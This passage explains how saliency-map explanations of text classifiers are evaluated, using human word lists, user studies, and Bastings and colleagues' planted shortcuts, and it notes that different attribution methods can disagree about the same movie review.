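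For the GRU, gradient times input scored 80%. The human lists were the same for both networks, so they can't explain the gap between 14% and 80%. Either the LSTM relied on odd words such as surnames, or gradient times input failed on it. The comparison with people doesn't show which, but relevance propagation found listed words in the same LSTM most of the time, which makes a failure of gradient times input more likely.

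Word lists from human readers are expensive, and a map scores worse against them for colouring "Kolstad" even if the classifier depends on that word. The lists are therefore better for measuring whether people will accept a map than whether it shows what the classifier depends on.

Other experiments measure what people can do with an explanation. Poerner and colleagues mention two such studies. In one, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), non-experts used explanations to remove misleading words from a text collection. In the other, by Selvaraju and colleagues (2017), non-experts tried to pick the more accurate of two image classifiers. Such tasks are closer to real use but hard to run on a large scale.

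Even a perfect map can be hard to interpret. In the ordered shortcut of Bastings and colleagues, the order of two tokens determines whether a review is labelled negative or positive. A correct map colours the same two tokens in both cases, so a reader would have to compare several reviews to work out the rule. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, so they planted only rules about particular tokens.

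Maps from different methods may also disagree. Bastings and colleagues show one movie review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any word from the norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate actors' names with a label could see the gradient-norm map as support and the gradient-times-input map as a refutation. The planted tests support using the norm of the gradient here because the classifier is BERT, but they would support using one of the other methods for an LSTM.
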